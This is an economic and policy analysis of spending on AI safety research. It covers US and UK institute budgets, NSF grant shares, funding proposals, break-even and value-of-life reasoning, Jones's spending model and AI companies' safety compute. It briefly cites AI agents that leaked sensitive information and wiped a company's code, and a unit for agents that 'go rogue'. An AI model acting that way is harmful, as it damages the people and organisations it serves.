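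The administration wants to spend more on some kinds of AI. Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that it requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers alongside a 10% cut in civilian research. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the $5 billion pledged for AI in science will come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. This could leave those agencies with less for everything else.

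### How much of it is for safety

The National Science and Technology Council lists six priorities for federal AI research. One is the security and resilience of AI systems, which includes making them easier to interpret and control but also defending against AI-driven cyberattacks. The council doesn't say how much goes to each priority.

The best evidence on the split is the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, a study of grants the NSF's computing directorate made in fiscal 2018–2022. The researchers searched the NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search was deliberately broad and returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of them not really about AI. They then drew 100 at random from each year and read the title and abstract of all 500.

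The researchers discarded the grants that weren't about AI and sorted the rest into six groups by main purpose. Four groups made up what the government calls "trustworthy AI": interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy. The other two were research to make AI more capable and research that applied existing AI to another subject, such as the climate. If a grant had several aims, they also recorded a second or third purpose.

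Interpretability and fairness each received about 2% of the money for AI research. Robustness and safety together received about 6%. Privacy's share grew from under 1% in 2018 to 5% or 6% in 2022. The four areas combined usually received 10–15%, with no clear trend. Including grants that had one of these areas as a secondary aim raised the share to about 18%. Much of the fairness and privacy work falls outside AI safety research as defined here, which leaves about 8% for interpretability, robustness and safety.

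The 2% figure is rough. If the grants were of similar size, 2% of 500 would be only ten grants over five years, and the actual number in the sample must be smaller because many of the 500 were not about AI. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Sorting the grants also required judgement, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, and an abstract may not mention all of a project's aims.

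The category is also broader than the work on language models that Watney wanted Congress to fund. The study's example of an interpretability grant is a project on which features of a CV make a hiring algorithm score it highly. That is worth knowing, but it wouldn't help an inspector find deception in a frontier model. The data end in 2022, just before ChatGPT drew far more attention to the safety of language models, so the share may have risen since.

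The NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research at the time of the study. If its other directorates divided their money as the computing one did, about $16 million of that went to interpretability and $48 million to robustness and safety, a total of 8%. The four big technology firms now spend $16 million on capital projects about every 12 minutes. Applying the same 8% to all $2.36 billion of federal research mainly about AI gives roughly $190 million a year for safety. The Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health may divide their money quite differently, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

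### The US testing centre

CAISI, which tests advanced models for the US government, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, or about three cents per US resident. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the previous two years, while the models it tests became far more capable. The 2026 funding deal sets aside at least $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the official explanation quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which tracks government technology budgets.

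Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more money. He said it was hard to recruit people who can test models because companies pay much more. $10 million would not pay for many testers at AI company salaries.

CAISI also has problems that a bigger budget wouldn't solve. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Neither the government nor the companies have to act on its findings.

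### Britain's October package

Transformer reported in July 2026 that Britain's equivalent body, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The British government had given the institute £240 million in its June 2025 spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It added £120 million in October 2026 as part of the package of about £600 million mentioned earlier.

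HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the £120 million. If both sums cover four years, the institute will have £90 million a year, or about $120 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That would be 12 times CAISI's budget, though the UK has a fifth of the US population.

The other lines of the package with a stated price bring it to £621 million. Most of them pay for something other than AI safety research:

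| Part of the package | Cash | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| Biosecurity | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, plus surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | AI tools that find weaknesses and defend networks |
| British AI companies and chip design | £138 million | Investment, public contracts and training |
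| Jobs, health prize and local projects | £68 million | Economic research, prizes and help with using AI |

Only the first line, which is 19% of the cash, is mainly for the safety of AI models, though some of the public contracts are also for AI security. The biosecurity and cyber money would not change how any model behaves, but it could reduce the harm from misused AI. For example, a country that detects an outbreak early is better protected whether or not a chatbot helped to cause it.

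The package grew before the Chancellor delivered his Budget. *Budget Bytes*, from the trade association techUK, counts more than £700 million and classes at least £415 million of it as AI security (the first three lines of the table). Professional Security's *Budget comments* also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. This is closer to safety work than most of the package, although responding to incidents is different from researching how to prevent them.

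OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are separate from the £621 million, and including them would make the package look almost a third bigger. The laboratory can spend them only with the company that issued them, so they can't cover salaries or equipment. They may also cost the companies less than £200 million, because each company values its credits at its own retail price. A credit costs a company only electricity and wear if its chips are idle, but nearly the full price if it has to turn away a paying customer.

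Britain's general AI research budget is much larger than the institute's. UKRI, the main public funder of British science, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years to 2030, or £400 million a year, according to an official announcement reproduced by UKPOL. The government has also committed up to £500 million to a unit that invests in British AI companies, according to DSIT, but neither sum is specifically for safety.

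### Other governments

Figures for other countries are harder to compare because governments count different things. The European Commission has aimed to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes. Its dedicated safety spending is far smaller. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million in total for outside help with assessing the most serious risks from AI models.

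In 2024, Canada's government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, most of it for computing power. It gave its new AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, about 2% of the total. That is around US$7 million a year, a little less than the US CAISI gets, but Canada has only about an eighth of the US population. Japan also has a safety institute, but the largest sum its government has discussed is about ¥1 trillion over five years to develop Japanese AI models.

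China publishes no total for its government's spending on AI research. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that it spent a few billion dollars in 2018, much less than many Americans had assumed. SCSP (2024), a US think tank concerned with technological competition, says that China has since been increasing its public research spending, subsidising computing power and giving companies data for training models. How much of this goes to safety is unknown.

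### What people have proposed

The largest proposal came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on competition with China and other rivals. In 2021 it recommended doubling non-defence AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That is nearly $100 per US resident and about ten times what the government spends now. CSIS supports more public research but accepts that the target may no longer be feasible while federal research budgets are shrinking.

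In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked public funders and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and related problems. A third of $3.3 billion is $1.1 billion a year.

If 8% of the whole budget went to robustness and interpretability, the same share as in the NSF's grants, the commission's plan to spend $32 billion a year would fund about $2.6 billion of safety research, more than twice as much as the researchers' plan. It would also fund more than $29 billion of other AI research, some of which would make AI systems more capable. Someone who worries that safety is falling behind might therefore prefer the researchers' plan, even though it would fund less safety research. That plan would need no new money, but it would take more than $800 million a year from other AI research, and the scientists who lost their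 grants would object.

Most other proposals are far smaller. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, has suggested $1.5 billion over five years, or $300 million a year. The Institute for Progress has proposed at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

The bill that has made the most visible progress in Congress is H.R. 9363, which would make CAISI permanent in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee unanimously approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment, FedScoop reported.

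Even if H.R. 9363 becomes law, CAISI might not get the money. The bill is an authorisation, which permits a programme and sets out what Congress may spend on it. The money comes from a separate appropriations bill, and appropriators often provide less than the authorised amount. They already fund CAISI, so they could also give it more money without waiting for H.R. 9363 to pass.

A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also make CAISI permanent. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that four senators from both parties introduced it in February 2026. The bill would set up prize competitions, require science agencies to publish at least 20 datasets, and have CAISI's parent agency develop ways of attacking and defending AI systems in tests. An earlier version passed committee in 2024 but went no further.

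### The sums side by side

The next table shows each sum as dollars per $1 million of three larger totals. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year. Its research spending was an estimated $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Private investment in US AI was $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS.

The British row uses British figures of about £1.4 trillion for public spending, £20 billion for public research and £3.4 billion for private AI investment. The CERN row uses rough totals of its member countries' budgets, but US figures for private investment. For Apollo and the Human Genome Project, the first two comparisons use the budgets of the time, and the last converts their costs to 2024 dollars. Most of the historical figures are approximate.

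| Programme or proposal | Amount a year | Per $1 million of government spending | Per $1 million of public research | Per $1 million of private AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spending now** | | | | |
| US non-defence AI research (2025 request) | $3.3 billion | $470 | $17,300 | $30,400 |
| US research mainly about AI, with defence (2025 estimate) | $2.36 billion | $340 | $12,300 | $21,600 |
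| NSF interpretability grants (estimate) | $16 million | $2.30 | $83 | $150 |
| CAISI | $10 million | $1.40 | $52 | $92 |
| UK AI Security Institute (if spread over four years) | £90 million | £64 | £4,500 | £26,000 |
| **Proposals** | | | | |
| H.R. 9363 for CAISI | $20 million | $2.90 | $104 | $180 |
| Institute for Progress for CAISI | $84 million | $12 | $440 | $770 |
| Obernolte's estimate for CAISI | $100 million | $14 | $520 | $920 |
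| New Lines Institute | $300 million | $43 | $1,600 | $2,800 |
| A third of public AI research | $1.1 billion | $160 | $5,700 | $10,100 |
| National Security Commission on AI | $32 billion | $4,600 | $166,000 | $294,000 |
| **Comparisons** | | | | |
| Apollo (average, 1960–73) | $1.8 billion then, $22 billion now | $12,000 | $130,000 | $200,000 |
| Human Genome Project (average, 1990–2003) | $210 million then, $480 million now | $150 | $3,000 | $4,400 |
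| CERN | $1.5 billion | $120 | $9,000 | $14,000 |

The last column overstates the importance of public money. Its measure of private investment counts only what investors put into AI companies, not what large firms spend from their own revenue, and the data are two years old. Four firms planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than six times the private investment counted here.

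Nearly all the proposals would be a small part of the federal budget. Even the $1.1 billion a year would take $160 of every $1 million the government spends, so its cost is a weak objection. The research budget is a tighter constraint, especially if Congress refuses to increase it. The commission's $32 billion would have taken a sixth of all federal research spending, including defence research.

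Britain's institute has a much larger budget relative to its country's private AI investment than CAISI does, partly because Britain has far less of that investment. Its budget is still small compared with the spending of the companies whose models it tests. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, according to CNA, about 100 times the institute's £90 million a year.

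### Apollo, the genome and CERN

People who want a large public programme often compare it to a famous past one. Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon, cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration. This was more than 1% of federal spending in those years. The same share today would be over $80 billion a year, so "an Apollo programme for AI safety" would be more than twice as big as the commission's plan for all non-defence AI research.

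Apollo also had a goal that anyone could check. Engineers knew the distance to the Moon, and most of the money went on building and testing rockets, spacecraft and launch sites. Alignment researchers don't agree on what a finished solution would look like or how to recognize one. There are also far fewer of them than the 400,000 or so people who worked on Apollo at its peak, and experienced researchers can't be trained quickly, even with more funding. A government that spent $80 billion a year on alignment would probably have to spend much of it on computing power or on other work relabeled as alignment.

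The Human Genome Project is much closer in size to what safety advocates want. The US government's share cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars over 13 years, or roughly $480 million a year in 2024 dollars. The interpretability effort Watney wants on this scale would cost about 30 times as much as the NSF's estimated interpretability grants. A third of public AI research funding would be almost exactly the same share of federal spending as the genome project was. The New Lines Institute's plan would be smaller.

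But the genome project's task was easier to divide up. Human DNA has about three billion letters, so laboratories could each take a section, and funders could measure progress and the cost per letter. The genome also stayed the same throughout the project. Interpretability researchers may spend two years studying a model while its developer replaces it several times, and a method that works on one model may fail on the next. The genome project had a commercial rival, the company Celera, but Celera was trying to read the same genome, whereas AI developers keep producing new models that nobody understands.

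CERN's budget is roughly $1.5 billion a year, about what the four big technology firms spend on capital projects in 18 hours. This understates the full cost, because universities and national agencies pay many of the visiting scientists and cover much of the cost of the detectors. CERN lets countries share costs, and it shows that governments can fund research for decades without expecting a commercial product.

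The larger difference is equipment. No company owns a rival to CERN's main particle accelerator, which has run since 2008 and stayed at the frontier of physics with periodic upgrades. An AI laboratory with the same budget would compete with companies for chips and have to replace its chips every few years. It could still do a lot of safety research on small and medium-sized models. To study frontier models, it would have to persuade the companies to give it access or train its own, which would require spending far more than CERN does.

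## How much safety spending would be worth its cost

Economists' standard way of helping governments decide how much to spend on preventing deaths is to compare the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it prevents. For AI safety research, this requires knowing how bad the harm could be and how much the research would reduce it. Estimates of the harm vary enormously, and nobody has measured the reduction. Economists can still calculate how effective the research would have to be to justify its cost.

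### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to reduce small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million or more. The newsletter Platypus Economics applies this value to airbags, which add about $6 billion a year to the cost of new American cars and prevent about 5,000 deaths, at a cost of $1.2 million per death prevented. At $10 million each, the benefit is $50 billion a year, far more than the airbags cost.

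### The break-even rule

A safety programme that costs S is worth paying for if

S < reduction in risk × loss avoided

If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed all 340 million people in the US would cause a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times the country's annual output (GDP). A $10 billion research programme would therefore break even if it lowered the chance of the disaster by about 3 in a million, for example from 1% to 0.9997%.

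$10 billion is about $29 for each US resident. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death should also pay $29 to avoid a 3 in a million chance. Airbags lower the average American's risk of death by about 15 in a million each year, so regulators already act on changes of this size.

The public money has to cause the reduction in risk. If companies would have achieved three-quarters of that reduction anyway, the programme's results would have to lower the risk by 12 in a million for the public money to account for 3 in a million. If the chance of the disaster is below 3 in a million to begin with, a $10 billion programme can't pay for itself by preventing it.

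The programme may cost more than its research budget. If applying the findings delayed useful AI products enough to cost 0.1% of one year's GDP, or about $29 billion, the total would be $39 billion, and the programme would have to lower the risk by 11 in a million to be worth its cost.

Break-even analysis starts with a cost and works out the smallest benefit that would justify it. The research organisation RAND used it in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026). According to a summary on the public discussion site Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), RAND examined whether a major national investment could pay for itself under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The summary contains no figures,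 and the $10 billion programme here is an illustration, not RAND's estimate.

### Losses short of catastrophe

The research could also pay for itself without preventing a catastrophe. If AI failures and misuse cost the US $100 billion a year for ten years, a $10 billion programme would break even by preventing 1% of the $1 trillion in losses.

The $100 billion is an assumption, equal to about a third of 1% of US GDP. If losses were only $10 billion a year, the research would have to prevent 10% of them to be worth its cost, and if they were $1 billion a year, it would have to prevent all of them.

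In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) explains how ordinary accidents could add up to large losses. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, so some accidents will happen despite any safety devices. Companies are now putting AI agents into systems like these, and Jackson cites agents that leaked sensitive information and wiped a company's code. In earlier work with David Frelinger, he used cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters to sketch AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. Losses would reach $100 billion a year with 100 incidents of $1 billion each, or 10,000 of $10 million each.

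If the research took five years to produce anything useful, only half of the ten years' losses would be left to prevent, so it would have to prevent 2% of the remaining losses to be worth its cost. Economists also value a future dollar less than one today, and discounting by 3% a year would raise that share to about 2.5%.

This case is easier to check than the one about extinction, because insurers and companies can record what incidents cost. But the companies that suffer these losses already have a reason to prevent them, so public money may add less here. If some accidents are inevitable, as Jackson argues, backups and emergency plans might also prevent more damage per dollar than research on models.

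### When to stop spending

A programme can break even overall and still be too big, because researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. The table shows this with invented figures, using the $3.4 quadrillion loss. In it, each doubling of the budget lowers the risk by another 1 in a million, which is worth $3.4 billion.

| Total budget | Reduction in risk | Value of the reduction | Value minus cost |
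|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 in a million | $6.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $2 billion | 3 in a million | $10.2 billion | $8.2 billion |
| $4 billion | 4 in a million | $13.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| $8 billion | 5 in a million | $17.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| $16 billion | 6 in a million | $20.4 billion | $4.4 billion |

All five budgets at least break even, but $4 billion is the best. Going from $4 billion to $8 billion costs another $4 billion and adds only $3.4 billion in benefits. A government should keep increasing spending until the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

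### Jones's model

Jones uses the same principle to estimate how much of its income a society should spend on preventing AI from causing human extinction. He assumes that companies will develop the technology and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

The model has one typical person, who lives through a period of T years. This person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of the period. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

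u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive. The discount factor β makes V count for slightly less because it lies in the future. Safety spending reduces the first term and raises the second. The best amount satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

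The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving.

Jones rearranges this to give s, the share of income to spend:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption)

Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value for η, the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and takes the risk δ to be 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times average US consumption of $56,000 a year. Multiplying η, δ and 180 gives 1.8%.

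For a fuller answer he needs to say how far each level of spending would lower the risk. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Jones sets δ₀, the risk with no spending, at 1%. He sets φ, the share of that risk that money can remove, at half, so no amount of spending can bring the risk below 0.5%. α controls how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets it by assuming that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and that each further year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk still left. These values are guesses, as he makes clear, and do not come from data on safety research.

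Jones values the life of a 40-year-old at $10 million now but $7.5 million at the end of the ten-year period, when the person has 30 years left to live instead of 40. The main version gives no weight to future generations. He also assumes that each dollar people give up matters more to them than the last, so someone who has given up a fifth of their consumption values the next dollar about 56% more than before.

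With these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows how the results change when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recommended spending (share of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
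| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
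| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending doesn't always raise the recommended amount. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, society can spend less and still end up safer. The $15 million case allows for AI that makes people richer or helps them live longer, which would give them more to lose.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations. It was zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of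 GDP and the share of simulations that recommended no spending fell to 12.8%.

He defends such large numbers by comparing them to the response to Covid-19. Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. Spread over ten years, the same loss would be 0.4% of GDP a year.

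Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, which would benefit if governments paid for research that made its products safer. He wrote the paper before the move, according to Platypus Economics. He said in an interview with Stanford's business school that he couldn't give the exact right number (Gilson, 2026).

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The recommended shares in the March 2025 paper are much too high given its own assumptions. Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's income. But his baseline plan costs 15.8% of income a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's income. It eliminates only two-thirds of the removable risk, so it costs about four times what it is worth.

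The cause seems to be that the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when it calculates the cost. Counting the cost of all ten years would reduce the recommended spending to zero, or almost zero, in every row of the table except the last, where it would be about 5% of GDP a year. The recommended spending would probably fall to zero in most of the simulations too. In the abstract of the book chapter based on the paper, Jones repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

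With this correction, the baseline assumptions justify spending only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The optimal amount would be 8.3% of GDP a year for a risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the survey did not ask specifically about the next decade.

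The simpler calculation that gave 1.8% has the same problem. The corrected result is to spend 1.8% of one year's consumption, spread over the whole decade, or about $34 billion a year. That is still about ten times CSIS's figure of $3.3 billion for all US non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025.

The two corrected answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about small budgets. In the simpler calculation, a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by the same percentage however small the budget is, so the first few billion dollars lower the risk a lot. In the full model, the first $10 billion lowers the risk by only about 1.8 in a million, less than the 3 in a million needed to break even.

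The full model may well underestimate the effect of the first few billion dollars, since it derives that effect from a guess about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. Suppose $1 trillion would eliminate half of the removable risk, instead of about $19 trillion (a year's income in the model). The first $10 billion would then lower the risk by about 35 in a million, which is worth roughly $117 billion if each life is valued at the full $10 million. The best amount to spend would be about $3.6 trillion over the decade, or a little over 1% of GDP a year. Jones's claim about 1% of GDP could therefore be right for a 1% risk, but only if the research were many times more effective than he assumed.

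### What a dollar of research buys

No study has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophe. There is little evidence even on laws and other policies. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) says the effectiveness of such measures is uncertain, so it surveys 24 US experts. The survey can show which measures experts favour, but not how many deaths each has prevented, because there is no record of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

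A programme's value is proportional to how much it lowers the risk. A $10 billion programme would be worth about $102 billion if it lowered the risk by 30 in a million, but only about $1 billion, or ten cents per dollar spent, if it lowered the risk by 0.3 in a million. Nobody can currently tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Research could also raise the risk, but Jones's model assumes that spending always lowers it. A better way of controlling AI agents, for example, might persuade companies to use them for jobs they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If a $10 billion programme had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 10 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it would lower the risk by 2 in a million on average. That reduction is worth $6.8 billion, which is less than the programme would cost.

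This uncertainty is a reason to fund several kinds of research and stop those that fail. Researchers can measure how often a model fails to follow its instructions in a test, even though they can't measure how many deaths the research prevents. Someone still has to judge how much a better test result would lower the risk outside the laboratory.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the loss is valued at $3.4 quadrillion, a project that lowered the risk by 1 in a million would be worth $3.4 billion. Almost anyone asking for money could claim an effect that small, and nobody could prove them wrong. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. If a trillion future people were each valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme would break even by lowering the risk by 1 in a billion.

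Leaving future generations out, as Jones does in his main results, brings the threshold back to 3 in a million. People who value future generations can still use this calculation, because it only tests whether the programme is worth paying for to protect people alive today, which is a more widely accepted reason.

Comparing the research with other ways of saving lives is a more demanding test. At the same cost per life as airbags, $10 billion would prevent about 8,300 deaths. To match that, AI safety research would have to lower the risk of everyone's death by about 25 in a million, eight times the break-even figure. A government that could still fund programmes as cost-effective as airbags should hold AI research to that standard.

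A small reduction in a larger risk is different from a small risk. For people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or 5%, lowering it by 3 in a million removes a very small part of a serious danger. For someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a million, preventing a catastrophe can't justify a $10 billion programme, though preventing ordinary losses still might.

### One country pays and everyone benefits

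If a US programme made an AI catastrophe less likely, it would protect people everywhere. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme would break even by lowering the risk by 1 in 8 million. This calculation overstates the benefit as economists normally measure it, because people with lower incomes can't pay as much to reduce risks.

The programme is worth just as much to Americans if foreigners also benefit, so the US threshold remains 3 in a million. But the benefit to foreigners gives every government a reason to wait for another one to pay, and this reason is stronger for small countries. A $10 billion programme would have to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 for a rich country of 10 million people to break even on its own.

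Sharing the cost would lower the risk reduction needed to break even. If rich countries with a combined population of 1 billion split the $10 billion by population, the programme would break even for them at a reduction of 1 in a million. The US share would be $3.4 billion.

Developers abroad would also have to use the results. If half of the danger came from foreign companies that ignored the research, the research would have to reduce the other half by twice the percentage to have the same overall effect.

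### How quickly the field could use the money

One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than the federal government spends on all research. Jones's model allows a country to spend that much on safety in the first year. In practice, experienced researchers are scarce, and a sudden increase in funding might mainly raise their pay. If the cost of research rose by half, $10 billion would buy two-thirds as much, and each project would have to be 50% more effective for the programme to break even.

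Some of the money might achieve nothing. If the field could use only $2 billion well and a government gave it $10 billion, that $2 billion would have to lower the risk by the full 3 in a million for the spending to break even. If the government spent only the $2 billion, it would break even by lowering the risk by about 0.6 in a million.

A budget that grew with the field would avoid some of this waste. If it started at $1 billion and rose by 50% a year, total spending would reach $10 billion during the fifth year. But slower spending would also delay results. If the chance of catastrophe were spread evenly over ten years and the results arrived after five, half of the risk would already have passed, and the research would have to reduce the remaining risk by twice the percentage to have the same benefit. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have a reason to accept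 more waste in exchange for faster results. If the danger is further off, a government can afford to spend more of the early money on training researchers.

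## What AI companies and donors spend on safety research

A public grant adds to safety research only if nobody else would have paid for the same work. Advocates of public funding say that AI companies can't or won't pay for enough safety research. Company accounts are detailed enough to test whether they can afford it, but it is harder to judge whether they will pay, because they disclose little about how they divide staff and compute.

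### Whether companies can afford it

A few years ago, it was plausible that AI companies couldn't afford to fund safety research. In April 2022, Anthropic had about 40 people and had just raised $580 million, according to *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (Financial Express, 2026). In May 2026, it raised $65 billion in a single round. By the time it published its share prospectus in October, it had raised $141 billion in total and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

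A company that employed 500 safety researchers at $2 million each a year and gave them $1 billion worth of compute annually (invented figures, and probably generous ones) would spend $2 billion a year. Anthropic's cash would cover that for 65 years. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for compute once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A year of the safety programme would cost less than three weeks of that contract. Running the programme between July and September 2026 would have increased OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss for those months by about 5%.

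Anthropic is in much better financial shape than its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 suggests. According to The Indian Express, $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, recorded because financial instruments that convert into Anthropic shares gained value as the company's valuation rose. The operating loss for the half was $693 million, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

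Anthropic can't spend all its cash freely, because it has agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute over about ten years. That is six times the cash it has on hand, so a slump in sales could leave it short. But the $2 billion-a-year programme would add only 2.5% to those commitments over ten years. Anthropic and OpenAI can now afford such a programme, though small developers that earn little from their models can't.

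Compute is a tighter limit than money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan points out that, by Anthropic's own account, demand for compute has exceeded what it has available. A chip running a safety experiment therefore can't serve a customer or help train the next model. A company that won't give up chips for safety research could afford the research but prefers to use the chips for something else.

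### What companies disclose

The best available measure of a company's safety effort is Anthropic's estimate, cited by Gan, that safety used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Gan also calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers made up at most 27–38% of its compute spending. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If all the remaining compute went to research and the week was typical, safety research used about $210–240 million of that spending, or $0.8–1 billion a year.

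That would be at least 80 times the budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, but only about 4% of Anthropic's compute. The estimate is very rough because Anthropic labelled the work on a best-effort basis, some of the compute went to internal uses other than research, and a different week might have given a different share.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much raising the safety share would delay a company's progress. It follows one company through the 18 months between the arrival of AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Halving the capability research share would delay the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts by 4.1 months. Moving 5 percentage points from capability research to safety, which would double the safety share, would delay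 it by less than three weeks.

The gain would be modest too, because the model assumes that doubling safety compute speeds up safety research by only about a fifth. Several of its other assumptions come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and none of the timings come from a real company's records. But if these estimates are roughly right, a leading company could do noticeably more safety research and lose little time, unless a rival was only weeks behind.

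Numbers for safety staff are even harder to find. Leading AI companies don't regularly publish a safety headcount or budget. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many work on safety. A safety headcount would also depend on where a company drew the line between safety and product work.

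OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute in July 2023, when it pledged 20% to a new safety team. Gan notes that this meant 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. If the company's compute has since grown tenfold, that amount is now 2% of the total.

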